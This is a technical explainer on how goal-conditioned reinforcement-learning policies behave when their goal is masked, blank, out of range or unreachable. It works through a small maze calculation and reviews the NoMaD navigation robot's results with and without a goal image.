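# What goal-conditioned policies do when the goal is absent, masked or out of range

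## Goal-conditioned policies and the ways a goal can be missing

A goal-conditioned policy chooses actions based on two inputs, the current situation and a goal. One policy can perform many tasks because an operator can change its behaviour by changing the goal, without retraining. Examples include robots that navigate to a photographed place, game-playing agents that accept a target score and language models that follow an instruction. The idea is older than deep learning. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) traces it to work that Schmidhuber and Huber published in 1990 and 1991, in which extra input patterns specified which task a learning system should carry out next.

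Designers mostly care about cases where the goal input is present and sensible. In other cases, the policy's behavior depends on how the goal went missing and how the policy learned, so some definitions are needed first.

### States, goals and values

For a delivery robot in an office building, the state s is everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position, the direction it faces and which doors are open. An action a is something the robot can do in one time step, such as rolling forward or turning. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. More precisely, Lee (2026), in the university lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, requires of the state that, given the current state and action, earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward. A single camera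 frame often doesn't meet this requirement, because two corridors can look alike, so engineers commonly give the policy a short run of recent observations instead.

A goal g is usually a state or part of one. In an example from *A tale of two goals* (2025), the goal fixes only the position of a robot's centre of mass and leaves the limbs free. A goal can also be a sentence, as *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes. For the delivery robot, g could be a room. From the same spot, the goal-conditioned policy π(a|s,g) may then turn left for the kitchen and right for the print room. A spot where the best action depends strongly on the goal is called a decision state. The goal matters much less halfway down a straight corridor.

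Training also needs a score. A reward is a number the robot collects at each step, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later: a reward t steps away counts γ^t times its face value. The value of a state is the expected discounted total from there onwards. Suppose the only reward is a 1 on arrival at the goal, and arrival takes T steps. Then

V(s,g) = E[γ^T],

where the average runs over chance events in the building and over any randomness in the policy. With γ = 0.9, a room ten steps away is worth 0.35 and a room twenty steps away 0.12. A room the robot never reaches is worth 0.

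The option with the highest average γ^T may not have the lowest average T. A lift that delivers the robot in 2 steps half the time and in 30 otherwise averages 16 steps, which is slower than a ramp that always takes 10. The lift still has the higher value, 0.43 against 0.35, because a quick arrival raises the average of γ^T more than a slow one lowers it.

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, define the reward differently, giving the agent 1 − γ for every step it spends at the goal. The value then equals the discounted share of time the agent spends at the goal, which is a discounted form of occupancy. If the agent can stay at the goal once it arrives, the discounted sum of rewards is exactly γ^T. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) proves that if it cannot stay, the discounted share equals E[γ^T] multiplied by the share the agent would have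 had if it had started at the goal.

### Two ways to train such a policy

The simpler method is imitation. If a robot sets out for the kitchen but ends up in the print room, the record of its trip still demonstrates how to get to the print room. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) built an algorithm on this observation in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*. The agent draws a goal, runs its current policy, and logs the states and actions. For every pair of moments in the log, the algorithm creates a training example. The input is the earlier state, the later state as the goal, and the number of steps between them, with the action the agent took in the earlier state as the correct output. A log with 50 time steps yields 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 examples. The network learns to give those actions high probability, the improved policy collects new logs, and the cycle repeats.

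Researchers call this trick hindsight relabelling. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, if the building has no chance events and the logs cover every possibility, the policy that best fits the relabelled examples also has the highest probability of being at the goal when time runs out. That objective does not reward taking the shortest path. E[γ^T] can still measure how well such a policy reaches goals, but the policy was not trained to maximise it.

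The other method is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy so that it collects more reward. If the reward comes only on arrival, an untrained robot almost never earns it and has almost nothing to learn from. Relabelling helps here too. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) stores each step of a trip with the original goal and again with other goals, such as the place where the trip ended. This is valid because the goal affects the robot's choices but not what those choices lead to. A left turn at the junction leads to the same corridor whatever the goal was. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) describes this method as the most common form of relabelling and states two assumptions, that each goal has a yes-or-no reward and that each state achieves exactly one identifiable goal. Rooms satisfy both assumptions, but an instruction like "tidy up quietly"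 satisfies neither.

A common variant, which *ACDC* (2026) uses for robot arms, gives a reward of −1 per step until the robot comes within a set tolerance of the goal, and 0 after that. If the episode ends on arrival, or the robot stays there, the discounted total increases linearly with γ^T, so the two reward schemes rank policies identically.

Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) point out in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* that relabelling gives plentiful supervision, but only for states the agent reached. For any other pairing of state and goal, the policy's behaviour depends on how the network generalises.

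### Five conditions that look alike

"The policy has no goal" can describe at least five situations. They differ in how far training settles what comes out.

The best-behaved case is a goal that designers hide in the same way they hid it during training. They replace the goal with a fixed mask in a share of the training examples, a technique called goal dropout. The navigation robot NoMaD works this way, and so do diffusion policies with classifier-free guidance, which combine a model's outputs with and without the goal. For an imitation learner that outputs action probabilities, the best possible fit to the masked examples is

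π(a|s) = Σ_g p(g|s) π(a|s,g),

where π(a|s,g) on the right stands for the behaviour in the logs and p(g|s) is how often g was the goal among examples recorded in state s. This is the unconditional policy. If 60% of the logged trips turned left at the junction, the masked robot should turn left 60% of the time. The masked examples come from trips that were going somewhere, so the result blends purposeful journeys and has never had a demonstration of idling. Reinforcement learning with a hidden goal has a different optimum: a route that pays best on average over the goals the robot might have had. Both methods constrain the output, at least in states the training data cover.

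If a policy was trained without a mask and an operator feeds it zeros, a grey image or gibberish, its training doesn't directly constrain what it does. The input may even be a valid goal. For example, if goals are map coordinates, (0, 0) is a location, and a well-trained robot will drive to it.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets and found that, as inputs became less familiar, outputs often drifted towards a constant. This constant was close to the best guess a model could make without seeing any input. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the fixed bias terms dominated the output. There were exceptions, including adversarial inputs.

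The constant depended on the training objective. In one task, a model earned +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so models trained to predict these rewards abstained increasingly often as the images degraded. Ordinary classifiers, which were never trained with abstaining as a correct answer, almost never abstained.

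A blank goal may often make a policy fall back on its average behaviour, but Kang and colleagues did not test policies acting over many steps, and they list imitation learning and reinforcement learning as future work. Their constant also ignores the entire input, whereas a robot with a blank goal still has an ordinary view of the corridor. Their experiments don't show whether such a robot falls back on the typical action for that corridor or for the whole building.

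In other systems the goal is an object in the world. A robot that learned to find a red charging dock may have no separate goal input, so an experimenter removes the goal by carrying the dock away. If every training scene contained a dock, a full view of the building without one is new to the robot, and its training does not determine how it will respond. The rest of the scene is still familiar and may contain cues that used to go with the dock, such as a particular corner. A robot that sees one room at a time has spent much of its training with no dock in sight, so it has practised what to do in a room without one. Its situation becomes new once it has searched every room and found no dock.

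Unlike a blank goal, an out-of-range goal carries information. If a robot trained on floors one to three is asked for floor four, the request is clear and may be achievable. Lee writes the training objective as an average over a chosen distribution of goals, so a goal with no weight in that average has no influence on training. Performance is generally most dependable on goals that training covered well. It may carry over to nearby unseen goals, but the policy can fail abruptly outside the trained region.

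A goal can be familiar and in range but still unreachable. If the kitchen door is locked, for example, no policy can reach the goal "kitchen". *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) defines a target as feasible within τ steps, from a given state and under a given policy, if the probability of reaching it in that time is above zero. The paper distinguishes targets that match no possible state from real states that can't be reached from the current one. In its test game, an agent can never put down a sword it has picked up, so picking one up makes every swordless state unreachable.

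Training methods differ in how they handle unreachable goals. Imitation on relabelled logs never pairs a state with a goal that is unreachable from it, since every relabelled goal is one that the agent reached. Reinforcement learning can include such pairs, because the original, failed goal stays in the data. But if no action leads to the goal, every action has value 0, so the objective favours none of them unless another term, such as an energy penalty, breaks the tie. Zhao and colleagues train a separate evaluator on targets from other episodes and on invented ones, so that its estimate of the distance to an infeasible target rises towards infinity. A planner can use that estimate to reject the target, but this does not settle what the underlying policy would do if it had to pursue the target anyway.

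### Crossing, staying and valuing

The question is which actions a trained policy π(a|s,g) chooses, and in which states it spends its time, when it runs from a start state under one of the five conditions. One natural conjecture is that it heads for somewhere central, from which it can easily reach many goals, as a taxi driver without a fare might. Three different findings can appear to support this conjecture.

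Suppose the building has three wings that meet at a junction. Each wing has a ten-step corridor that ends in a lobby, with four rooms one step beyond the lobby. All twelve rooms are equally likely goals, and ordinary trips run between two different rooms picked at random. The figures below follow from the floor plan.

| Place | Trips that pass through | Average distance to a room | Average value, γ = 0.9 | Average value, γ = 0.99 |
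|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 73% | 11.0 steps | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Middle of a corridor | 48% | 12.7 steps | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Lobby | 58% | 14.3 steps | 0.37 | 0.87 |

A crossing point is a state that many routes pass through, a property network analysts measure as betweenness. The junction is the busiest crossing point here, but a robot on ordinary errands spends only about 4% of its time there, since each pass takes one step and the average trip takes more than sixteen. We therefore learn very little from seeing a goalless robot pass through the junction, because almost any behaviour that copies normal traffic would do the same.

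A central state has a short average distance to the possible goals. Ranking states by centrality gives a different order than ranking them by traffic. More trips use the lobby than the middle of the corridor, but the lobby is farther from the rooms on average. To show that a policy stays in central states, an experimenter has to measure the share of time it spends in each state (its occupancy) and compare that with the same policy's occupancy when it has goals.

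An option-rich state has a high goal-reaching value averaged over the possible goals. The lobby has the highest average when γ = 0.9, because its four nearby rooms outweigh the eight distant ones, but the junction has the highest when γ = 0.99. So calling a state option-rich means little without specifying the discount factor and the distribution of goals. A single unreachable room makes the average distance infinite but only lowers the average value by that room's contribution.

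It is harder to show that a policy values options than to show that it stays somewhere central. If a value network has learned E[γ^T] correctly, its output averaged over goals will be high in states with many options. This follows arithmetically, and nothing in ordinary operation makes the policy act on that average. A robot might also linger at the junction because many of its training trips began there. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need to change which goals a place gives access to, keep the starting points and traffic as similar as possible, retrain the policy, and see whether the resting place moves.

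## Five candidate defaults computed on a small maze

A maze of nine squares is small enough to calculate exactly what a policy would do without a goal, yet it allows five different answers. The maze has a hub with four arms, pointing north, east, south and west. Each arm has a middle square next to the hub and an end square beyond it. The four end squares are the goals, all equally likely. At each step the robot moves to a neighbouring square or stays where it is. The maze and all its figures are an original calculation, not a published experiment.

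The baseline is ordinary goal-directed behaviour. The robot starts at one end, takes the shortest route to a goal at one of the other three ends, and then receives its next goal. Every trip takes four steps: to a middle, the hub, another middle and the goal. The robot therefore spends 25% of its time at the hub, 50% in the middles and 25% at the ends. The hub is the most central state, at an average of 2 steps from the four goals, against 2.5 for a middle and 3 for an end. A claim that a goalless robot prefers the centre therefore requires evidence that it spends more than 25% of its time at the hub.

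| What the robot has in place of a known goal | What it does | Hub | Middles | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing (baseline) | Walks from end to end | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| A mask that also appeared in training | Random walk | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| A new random goal at every step | Random walk with an inward pull | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| The average of the training movements | Stops at the hub or in a middle, depending on the start | 100% or 0% | 0% or 100% | 0% |
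| A goal it can only find by search | Tours the ends (shares are for a repeating tour) | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| A goal that someone will announce later | Waits at the hub, if γ is above 0.577 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

### Hiding the goal during training

Suppose a network learns by imitation from the ordinary trips, with goal dropout. Trips leave the hub by each arm equally often, so the masked policy picks each arm with probability 1/4. Moves from a middle square go outwards half the time and inwards half the time, so the policy picks each direction with probability 1/2. From an end it always moves inwards. This is a random walk, in which every neighbouring square is equally likely to come next.

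Over a long run, a random walk on a connected maze visits each square in proportion to its number of neighbours. The hub has four neighbours, each of the four middles has two and each of the four ends has one, for a total of 4 + 8 + 4 = 16. The walk therefore spends 25% of its time on the hub, 50% on the middles and 25% on the ends, the same occupancy as in the training trips.

The masked robot's journeys look quite different from the training trips, which get from one end to another in four steps. The robot does the same with probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 19%, and needs 10.7 steps on average to reach a different end. Half the time it turns round in the first middle square, which no training trip did.

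In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) describe the general case, in which the data come from several unknown policies. They consider a mixture policy that, in each state, weights those policies by how likely each is to be the one acting there. The mixture has the average occupancy of its components, but what follows a particular state and action is generally different. In the maze, a robot that has just stepped from an end into a middle square reaches the hub on the next step in every training trip, but only half the time under the mask.

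Lawson and colleagues use this difference by training a model to predict where the mixture could end up, including places that no single recorded trip connects. The predictions then serve as extra training goals. On navigation tasks that require joining pieces of separate trips, average success rose from 31% to 79%.

If the network's input also includes the square the robot has just left, the network can infer the direction of travel. The policy that best fits the masked examples then keeps the robot moving in the same direction through each middle square and, at the hub, picks one of the other three arms. The robot makes complete, efficient trips between random ends, still with the 25/50/25 split. Many robot policies take in several recent camera frames, so a masked robot can look purposeful even though nobody has given it a destination.

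The result also depends on which trips the data contain. If every training trip starts at the hub and stops at an end, every recorded move from a middle square goes outwards. The masked robot leaves the hub at once and reaches an end in two steps. It stays there if the log records the stop as a "stay" action. If the log finishes on arrival, training doesn't determine what the robot does next. The robot leaves the hub even though half of all recorded moves in these data start there.

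### Why the occupancy matches, and when it doesn't

The match is an instance of a general result about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* state it for a finite number of states and actions. Take any way of acting, however much it depends on the past, and any distribution of start states. Then some memoryless policy, which looks only at the current state, has the same discounted occupancy. It is

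π′(a|s) = ν(s,a) / ν(s),

where ν(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times the original behaviour takes action a in state s, and ν(s) is the total over all actions. A robot that receives a goal at the start of a trip and follows it to the end is one of these past-dependent ways of acting, if an observer leaves the goal out of the description of the state. Apart from the discounting, a masked imitation learner estimates the same ratio.

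The proof amounts to counting arrivals. The discounted visits to a state s′ consist of the times the robot starts there plus the times it arrives from somewhere else:

ν(s′) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} ν(s) π′(a|s) P(s′|s,a),

where μ is the distribution of start states and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The original behaviour satisfies this equation, because ν(s) π′(a|s) equals ν(s,a) by construction. The occupancy of π′ satisfies it as well. For γ below 1 the equation has only one solution, so the two occupancies are the same.

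Derman and Strauch (1966) proved a version of this result without discounting in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*. For any rule, they construct another that depends only on the current state and time step, and that gives each state and action the same probability as the original rule does at every step. The proof is by induction on the time step. If the two rules give the same probabilities for the current state and action, they must give the same probabilities for the next state. In each next state, the new rule chooses actions with the same frequencies as the original, so the action probabilities match too.

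Removing the clock takes more care over an infinite run. Suppose the maze robot starts at the hub and, with probability 1/2, stays there forever. Otherwise it walks to an end and stays there. Averaged over many runs, it spends half its long-run time at the hub, half at the ends and none in the middles. No fixed rule based only on the current square can produce this average. If the rule ever lets the robot leave the hub, the robot either keeps returning, and so keeps spending time in the middles, or eventually stops returning, and its share of time at the hub falls to zero.

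Derman and Strauch cite an earlier theorem that excludes such cases. It requires every fixed deterministic rule to have at most one group of states in which the system can circulate forever. The maze doesn't meet this requirement, because a rule that always goes outwards from a middle square traps the robot in whichever arm it enters. The theorem doesn't cover the masked robot, so the 25/50/25 result is based on the count of neighbours instead.

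Textbooks had reported the equivalence for decades for countable sets of states and actions, according to *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (Laroche and Tachet Des Combes, 2023). The paper extends it to continuous sets, which a real robot needs, and shows that it can fail when the expected number of visits is infinite.

Strauch and Veinott (1966), in *A property of sequential control processes*, considered a controller that picks one of several rules at random at the start, much as a robot might draw a hidden goal. They showed that a single rule can give each whole journey the same probability as the random draw does. That rule may need memory, and in the maze it is enough to remember one square.

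For a masked robot, the match depends on several conditions, and the maze shows what happens when they fail.

- **The same start states.** In the data where trips run from the hub to an end, each trip visits one hub, one middle and one end, so the shares are a third each. The masked robot reproduces them only if someone keeps putting it back at the hub. Left alone, it ends up spending nearly all its time at an end.
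- **Full observation.** Suppose the camera cannot distinguish a middle from an end, and an outward move at an end leaves the robot in place. Two thirds of the ordinary moves from these look-alike squares go inwards, so the masked robot goes inwards with probability 2/3 in all of them. Its time at the hub rises from 25% to 31% for no reason other than poor eyesight.
- **No unrecorded stopping that depends on the goal.** Suppose trips start at the hub, half the goals are middle squares, and the log closes on arrival. The training trips divide their visits 40/40/20 between hub, middles and ends. But every recorded move from a middle goes outwards, so the masked robot always continues to an end and its visits split into equal thirds. Recording "stop" as an action restores the match.

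Relabelling does not usually change the result. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) point out in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that it leaves the distribution of states unchanged, so the goal-free policy matches the behaviour in the data. This assumes that training uses each logged step equally often. The method of Ghosh and colleagues makes an example from every pair of moments, which gives early steps more weight than late ones and can shift the action frequencies if behaviour changes during a trip.

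Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the policy determines which states it visits, so the data are not fixed. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (2025) adds an unconditional branch to PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and notes that this dependence makes hiding the conditioning input more delicate. A robot that acts with its goal masked during training changes its own data, and the occupancy result doesn't predict where that process will settle.

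### Redrawing the goal at every step

An experimenter could leave the goal input working and feed it a new random end at every step. From a middle square, three of the four possible goals lie inwards, so the robot moves inwards with probability 3/4. At an end, it stays put if that end comes up, which has probability 1/4, and otherwise moves inwards.

In the long run, the traffic between hub and middles must balance, and so must the traffic between middles and ends. If h, m and e are the shares of time in the hub, the middles and the ends, then

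h = ¾m and ¼m = ¾e.

Since the shares add up to 1, the robot spends 36% of its time at the hub, 48% in the middles and 16% at the ends.

The redrawing robot and the masked robot both follow a weighted average of the goal-conditioned policies, but the weights differ. In the north middle square, half of all training moves belong to trips towards the north end. The other half belong to trips that have just left the north end, split evenly between the other three goals. The masked policy therefore gives the north end a weight of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. Redrawing gives every end a weight of 1/4 because it ignores what the robot's location suggests about the goal.

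Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, use the overall frequencies. They define a goal-free "base policy" as the average of the goal-conditioned policies weighted by how often each goal occurs, and describe it as the agent's "habit" when the goal is unknown. Elsewhere in the paper they give the conversion between the two weightings:

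p(g|s) = p(g) × p(s|g) / p(s).

When g is the north end and s is the north middle square, p(g) is 1/4. One in four moves on a trip to the north end starts from that square, so p(s|g) is also 1/4. Over all trips, p(s) is 1/8, so the formula gives 1/2, as expected. The two weightings agree at the hub because a robot there could be heading anywhere.

Goal dropout can produce either policy. If the examples come from recorded trips, it produces the plain random walk. If a planner labels every square with the correct move for every goal, the robot's location no longer gives any information about its goal, and dropout produces the policy that spends 36% of its time at the hub. That is 11 percentage points more than a robot with ordinary goals spends there, enough to look like a preference for the centre, but the increase comes entirely from how the training set was built.

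### Averaging the movements

Both random walks choose one of the training moves at random. A network that outputs a single movement and is trained on squared error outputs the mean of those moves instead. At the hub, equal numbers of moves north, south, east and west average to zero, so the robot stops.

The robot can also stop in a middle square, because movements through it cancel in the ordinary trips too. If the robot starts at an end, it moves one square in and stalls there, before reaching the hub. From where it stops, we can infer where it started and where the training movements cancel, but not which places are useful.

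Planner-labelled data make the same network much more misleading. Suppose the arms are continuous corridors, so that the robot can move a fraction of a square. Between the hub and the end of an arm, three of the four goals lie inwards and one lies outwards, so the mean movement is half a square inwards per step. The robot drifts to the hub and stops. Moving one square inwards brings it one step nearer to three goals and one step farther from the fourth, which reduces the average distance by half a step. The averaged movement is therefore in the direction that reduces average distance, even though the network has never learned a distance or a value.

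The underlying problem is well known in imitation learning. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that squared-error training returns the mean of the valid actions, which is typically not valid itself. In one of its examples, a robot arm can reach the same point with several sets of joint angles, but the average of two sets may not reach it. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) makes the same criticism of squared error in driving. In that paper, a basic diffusion model, which samples actions instead of averaging them, could express conflicting left and right turns but could also be inconsistent when driving through complex urban areas without a route.

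Models that sample actions can still have this problem. One common design uses a hidden random variable to select among the possible actions. Datres and colleagues prove that, to reproduce K equally likely options without error, this variable must carry at least log K of information about the action. In the maze, that means two bits at the hub, one bit in a middle square and none at an end. A widely used training penalty discourages this information, and if the penalty is too strong, the network can no longer keep the options apart. Diffusion policies have a different problem. They turn random noise into actions, and a map that changes only gradually cannot give much probability to many well-separated actions. The map must either switch sharply between them or produce some actions in between. A real masked policy could therefore behave like a random walk most of the time and occasionally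 stall at the hub.

Policies won't necessarily stall everywhere. Datres and colleagues found few situations with several valid actions in standard robot simulation benchmarks, and plain regression remained competitive there. But removing a goal can create such situations. Every square in the maze has one correct move when the goal is visible, but only the ends do when it is hidden. The navigation robot NoMaD faces the same difficulty at real junctions when a mask replaces its goal image.

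### Searching for a goal that nobody reveals

Reinforcement learning with a hidden goal rewards a policy for finding the goal. Suppose the goal is at one of the ends, and the robot starts at the hub and can identify the goal only by reaching it. The best plan is to visit the ends one after another, which takes 2, 6, 10 and 14 steps to reach them, an average of 8. No plan can do better, since the nearest end is two steps from the hub and each further end is four steps from the last. At γ = 0.9, the tour has an average value of 0.48, while staying at the hub has a value of 0.

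The tour requires the robot to remember which ends it has already tried. A robot that remembers only the previous square takes 11 steps on average, because it sometimes returns to an end it has already checked. The plain random walk takes 28 steps on average. Choosing the best probability of moving outwards from a middle square, about 54%, only reduces the random walk's average to 27.9.

A tour that repeats endlessly has the same 25/50/25 occupancy as ordinary errands and the masked random walk. An observer has to tell the three apart by the order of visits, especially turns in the middle squares and repeat visits to an end.

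The best policy also depends on the reward. Suppose the robot earns a reward for every step it spends at the goal, but receives no signal that it is earning one. Each step at any end then earns a reward with probability 1/4, and moving between ends only wastes time, so the best policy is to walk to the nearest end and stay there.

### Waiting for an announcement

The hub finally becomes the right place to stop if someone will announce the goal later and arriving before the announcement doesn't count. The robot should then wait wherever the value, averaged over the four possible goals, is highest. Those averages are

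hub: γ²  
middle: (γ + 3γ³)/4  
end: (1 + 3γ⁴)/4.

At γ = 0.9, the expected discounted reward is 0.81 for waiting at the hub, 0.772 at a middle square and 0.742 at an end. A middle square is never the best place to wait. The hub is better than an end whenever γ is above 1/√3, about 0.577. Below that, the reward for a distant goal shrinks so quickly that the robot does better to wait at one end in case the goal appears there.

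A robot that moves only when the next square has a higher average value may not reach the hub, even when the hub is the best square. For γ between 0.577 and 0.693, a middle square has a lower average value than an end, so a robot at an end would stay there, although the hub two steps away is better.

The best place to wait can also change when some goals are more likely than others. Waiting at an end is better than waiting at the hub once the probability that the goal is at that end exceeds γ²/(1 + γ²), which is about 45% at γ = 0.9.

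If early arrival does count, waiting at the hub is better only when the announcement is near. Suppose it is three steps away. The robot can walk to an end and, if that isn't the goal, turn back. When the announcement comes, the robot is in a middle square, three steps from each remaining goal. This plan is worth (γ² + 3γ⁶)/4, against γ⁵ for waiting, and it is better for every γ between 0 and 1. If the announcement comes later, the advantage of looking first is clearer, since the robot can check an end and be back at the hub in time. At γ = 0.9, waiting is better only if the announcement is one or two steps away.

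Agents that must act before they know their goal sometimes choose actions by their average value across the possible goals. This differs from averaging policies or movements, even when all three methods give each goal a weight of 1/4. In a middle square at γ = 0.9, averaging the policies sends the robot inwards three times out of four, averaging the movements moves it inwards at half speed, and averaging the values sends it inwards every time. At the hub, the robot with averaged policies leaves at once, while the other two stop.

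An observer who sees a robot stop at the hub therefore can't tell whether it compared the values of different places or averaged conflicting movements. Setting the discount factor γ to 0.5 would distinguish the two explanations. The average value would then be 0.25 at the hub and 0.30 at an end, so a robot that waits where the average value is highest would stop at an end instead. The shortest routes to the goals don't depend on γ, so the network that averages movements would still stop at the hub.

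## NoMaD: a navigation robot with its goal image masked

Sridhar, Shah and colleagues (2023) built *NoMaD*, a single policy that can drive a small robot with or without a photograph of its destination. Earlier systems typically used one model to reach a known goal and another to decide where to look for one that isn't known. An operator switches NoMaD between these two jobs by masking or unmasking the goal image.

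### How the mask works

The policy receives the current camera image, several earlier ones and, optionally, a goal image. One image encoder turns each camera image into a token, a list of 256 numbers that summarises it. A second encoder processes the current image and the goal image together to produce the goal token, which can therefore represent how the two views relate. A transformer combines the tokens using attention, which controls how much each token contributes. It produces a context vector c, which is the only input to the part of the network that chooses a path.

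When the goal mask is on, the transformer's attention gives the goal token no weight, so the image in the goal slot has no effect on the output. The current view still affects the output because it also has its own token. During training, the mask is on with probability 0.5, so the policy learns to act without a goal from about half the examples.

NoMaD was trained on over 100 hours of real trips by several kinds of robot. Devarakonda, Goswami and colleagues (2026) note in *VANDERER* that policies like this one typically use a later frame from the same trip as the goal image. The training objective does not reward the robot for seeing new places.

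### Sampling one path out of several

Because the average of a left turn and a right turn may lead into a wall, NoMaD uses a diffusion model, which starts with random numbers and turns them into a short path by removing noise in ten steps. If a_k is the path with k steps still to go, each step computes

a_{k−1} = α (a_k − γ ε(c, a_k, k) + z),

where ε is a network's estimate of the noise in the path, z is a little fresh noise, and α, γ and the size of z follow a fixed schedule. To train ε, Sridhar and colleagues add known noise to recorded paths and penalise the squared error of the network's estimate.

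Squared error still makes the network predict an average, but here the average is over the noise that could have produced the current noisy path. Suppose half the training trips turn left at a junction and half turn right. At first the path is almost pure noise and could have come from either turn, so the estimate pulls it towards the middle. Random differences soon make the path lean one way. Once it leans left, it is unlikely to have come from a right turn, so the remaining steps complete the left turn. A different random start can lead to a right turn.

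In NoMaD's published examples, the masked policy's sampled paths follow corridors, avoid obstacles, and split into separate groups at intersections. When the operator supplies a goal image, the paths narrow to the branch that leads to the goal. With a different goal image, they narrow to the other branch. These are individual illustrations without counts, so they don't show whether the masked policy takes each branch as often as the training trips did.

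### What the exploration scores measure

Sridhar and colleagues then tested how well robots could search unfamiliar indoor and outdoor places for a goal. They compared NoMaD with several alternatives, including a masked version of ViNT, the navigation transformer that NoMaD extends.

| Method | What it does without a goal image | Success | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoMaD | Samples whole paths by diffusion | 98% | 0.2 |
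| Autoregressive | Builds a path from coarse steps, one after another | 90% | 2.0 |
| Subgoal diffusion | Generates goal images for a goal-conditioned policy | 77% | 1.7 |
| Random subgoals | Takes goal images from the training data | 70% | 2.7 |
| Masked ViNT | Predicts a single path | 50% | 1.0 |

Masked ViNT used the same kind of goal masking and the same training data as NoMaD but scored lower, which suggests that a masked policy benefits from being able to represent several possible actions. The autoregressive policy complicates this explanation. It could in principle have represented several paths, but Sridhar and colleagues found that it mostly predicted one average path. It still succeeded in 90% of searches, although with ten times as many collisions as NoMaD.

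The random-subgoal method resembles the maze robot that received a new random goal at every step, except that the method's goal images came from the training data. They showed places outside the unfamiliar test environment, so the robot was pursuing goals it couldn't reach.

Success also depended on the image encoder. Three versions of the diffusion policy with other encoders, each able to hide the goal, had success rates from 32% to 68%. In theory, the same masked examples define the same best-fitting unconditional policy, but these networks evidently learned different approximations of it.

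Masking didn't measurably reduce performance in either mode. NoMaD's single network matched both a diffusion policy that Sridhar and colleagues trained only for undirected driving, which scored 98%, and a separate ViNT policy for reaching goals, which scored 92%.

The 98% measures a larger system that included the masked policy, so it doesn't show that masking the goal is enough to make a robot explore. As the robot drove, it built a topological map, a graph whose nodes are camera images and whose edges join places that the policy estimated the robot could drive between. A planner used this map to send the robot towards frontiers, the boundaries of the explored area. At a junction, the masked policy generated drivable paths down the different branches and the planner chose one. The preference for new places therefore came from the planner and its map.

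The scores also don't show whether the policy prefers central states. Sridhar and colleagues did not report how much of its time the robot spent at junctions, and the planner's choices would have affected that figure.

### The masked policy without a planner

Devarakonda and colleagues ran the most extensive test of NoMaD driving without a map. They fine-tuned it on simulated towns, then ran it three times in each of five towns it hadn't seen. Each run lasted 5,000 simulated seconds at roughly walking pace. On average, NoMaD covered 53.7% of the road network, and 43% of the distance it drove was on new road.

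A conventional frontier-search robot covered 27.8%, with 23% of its driving on new road, even though it had a depth camera and exact position data. The comparison favors NoMaD because frontier search often headed for gaps between buildings that a car couldn't drive through, while NoMaD had learned from trips that stayed on roads. NoMaD's advantage could come from having learned where cars drive, without any tendency to seek out new places.

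NoMaD often repeated its routes, as expected of a policy that copies ordinary traffic and keeps only a few recent images. Devarakonda and colleagues' own system adds a longer memory. It predicts what the camera would see after each candidate path, compares that with earlier views and steers the diffusion model towards unfamiliar scenes. This raised average coverage to 61.0% and the share of new road to 54%, although plain NoMaD covered more of the smallest town, 82.9% against 67.7%.

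One simplified version of their system chose the most novel-looking path afresh each time it planned, and at a junction it often switched between two unexplored branches instead of committing to one. A masked policy that draws a new random path at every planning step could have the same problem, at least until its recent images show that a turn has begun.

Devarakonda and colleagues also adjusted the number of training trips at turns because some towns had too many straight roads. How often the masked policy turns partly reflects this choice.

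In smaller indoor spaces, collisions ended or disrupted much of the wandering. In *PathLift*, Shin, Suh and colleagues (2026) ran NoMaD without a goal ten times on a real robot in a 12 × 10 m area, starting from the same position each time. The robot travelled an average of 7.9 m in 30 seconds before hitting something.

NoMaD outputs the shape of a path but not its length in metres, and the basic version in this test used one fixed scale to convert it. When Shin and colleagues used depth measurements to rescale and slightly adjust each path, the average distance before a collision rose to 11.7 m. Some of the early collisions therefore came from the conversion to metres rather than the policy's choice of direction. The average time before a collision rose more, to 71 seconds, partly because the robot moved more slowly.

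In *ODG-NoMaD*, Bastian, Shetty and colleagues (2026) ran the original masked policy in a simulated office of 9.2 × 5.2 m. In three of nine runs, it finished within half a metre of a target it had no information about, which may be little more than luck in such a small room. It collided with something in all nine runs.

The example routes from Bastian and colleagues show the robot wandering, revisiting places and stopping in open space. The stop looks like the one in the maze, where opposite movements cancelled out, but they did not test what caused it. So few runs in one room are weak evidence that the robot tends to stop in any particular place.

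They then nudged the last denoising steps towards the direction of a planned route, without retraining the network. In the same office, the robot reached the target in all nine runs without a collision. The masked policy could evidently produce paths that led to the target, but it did not favour them.

### Models with several kinds of goal

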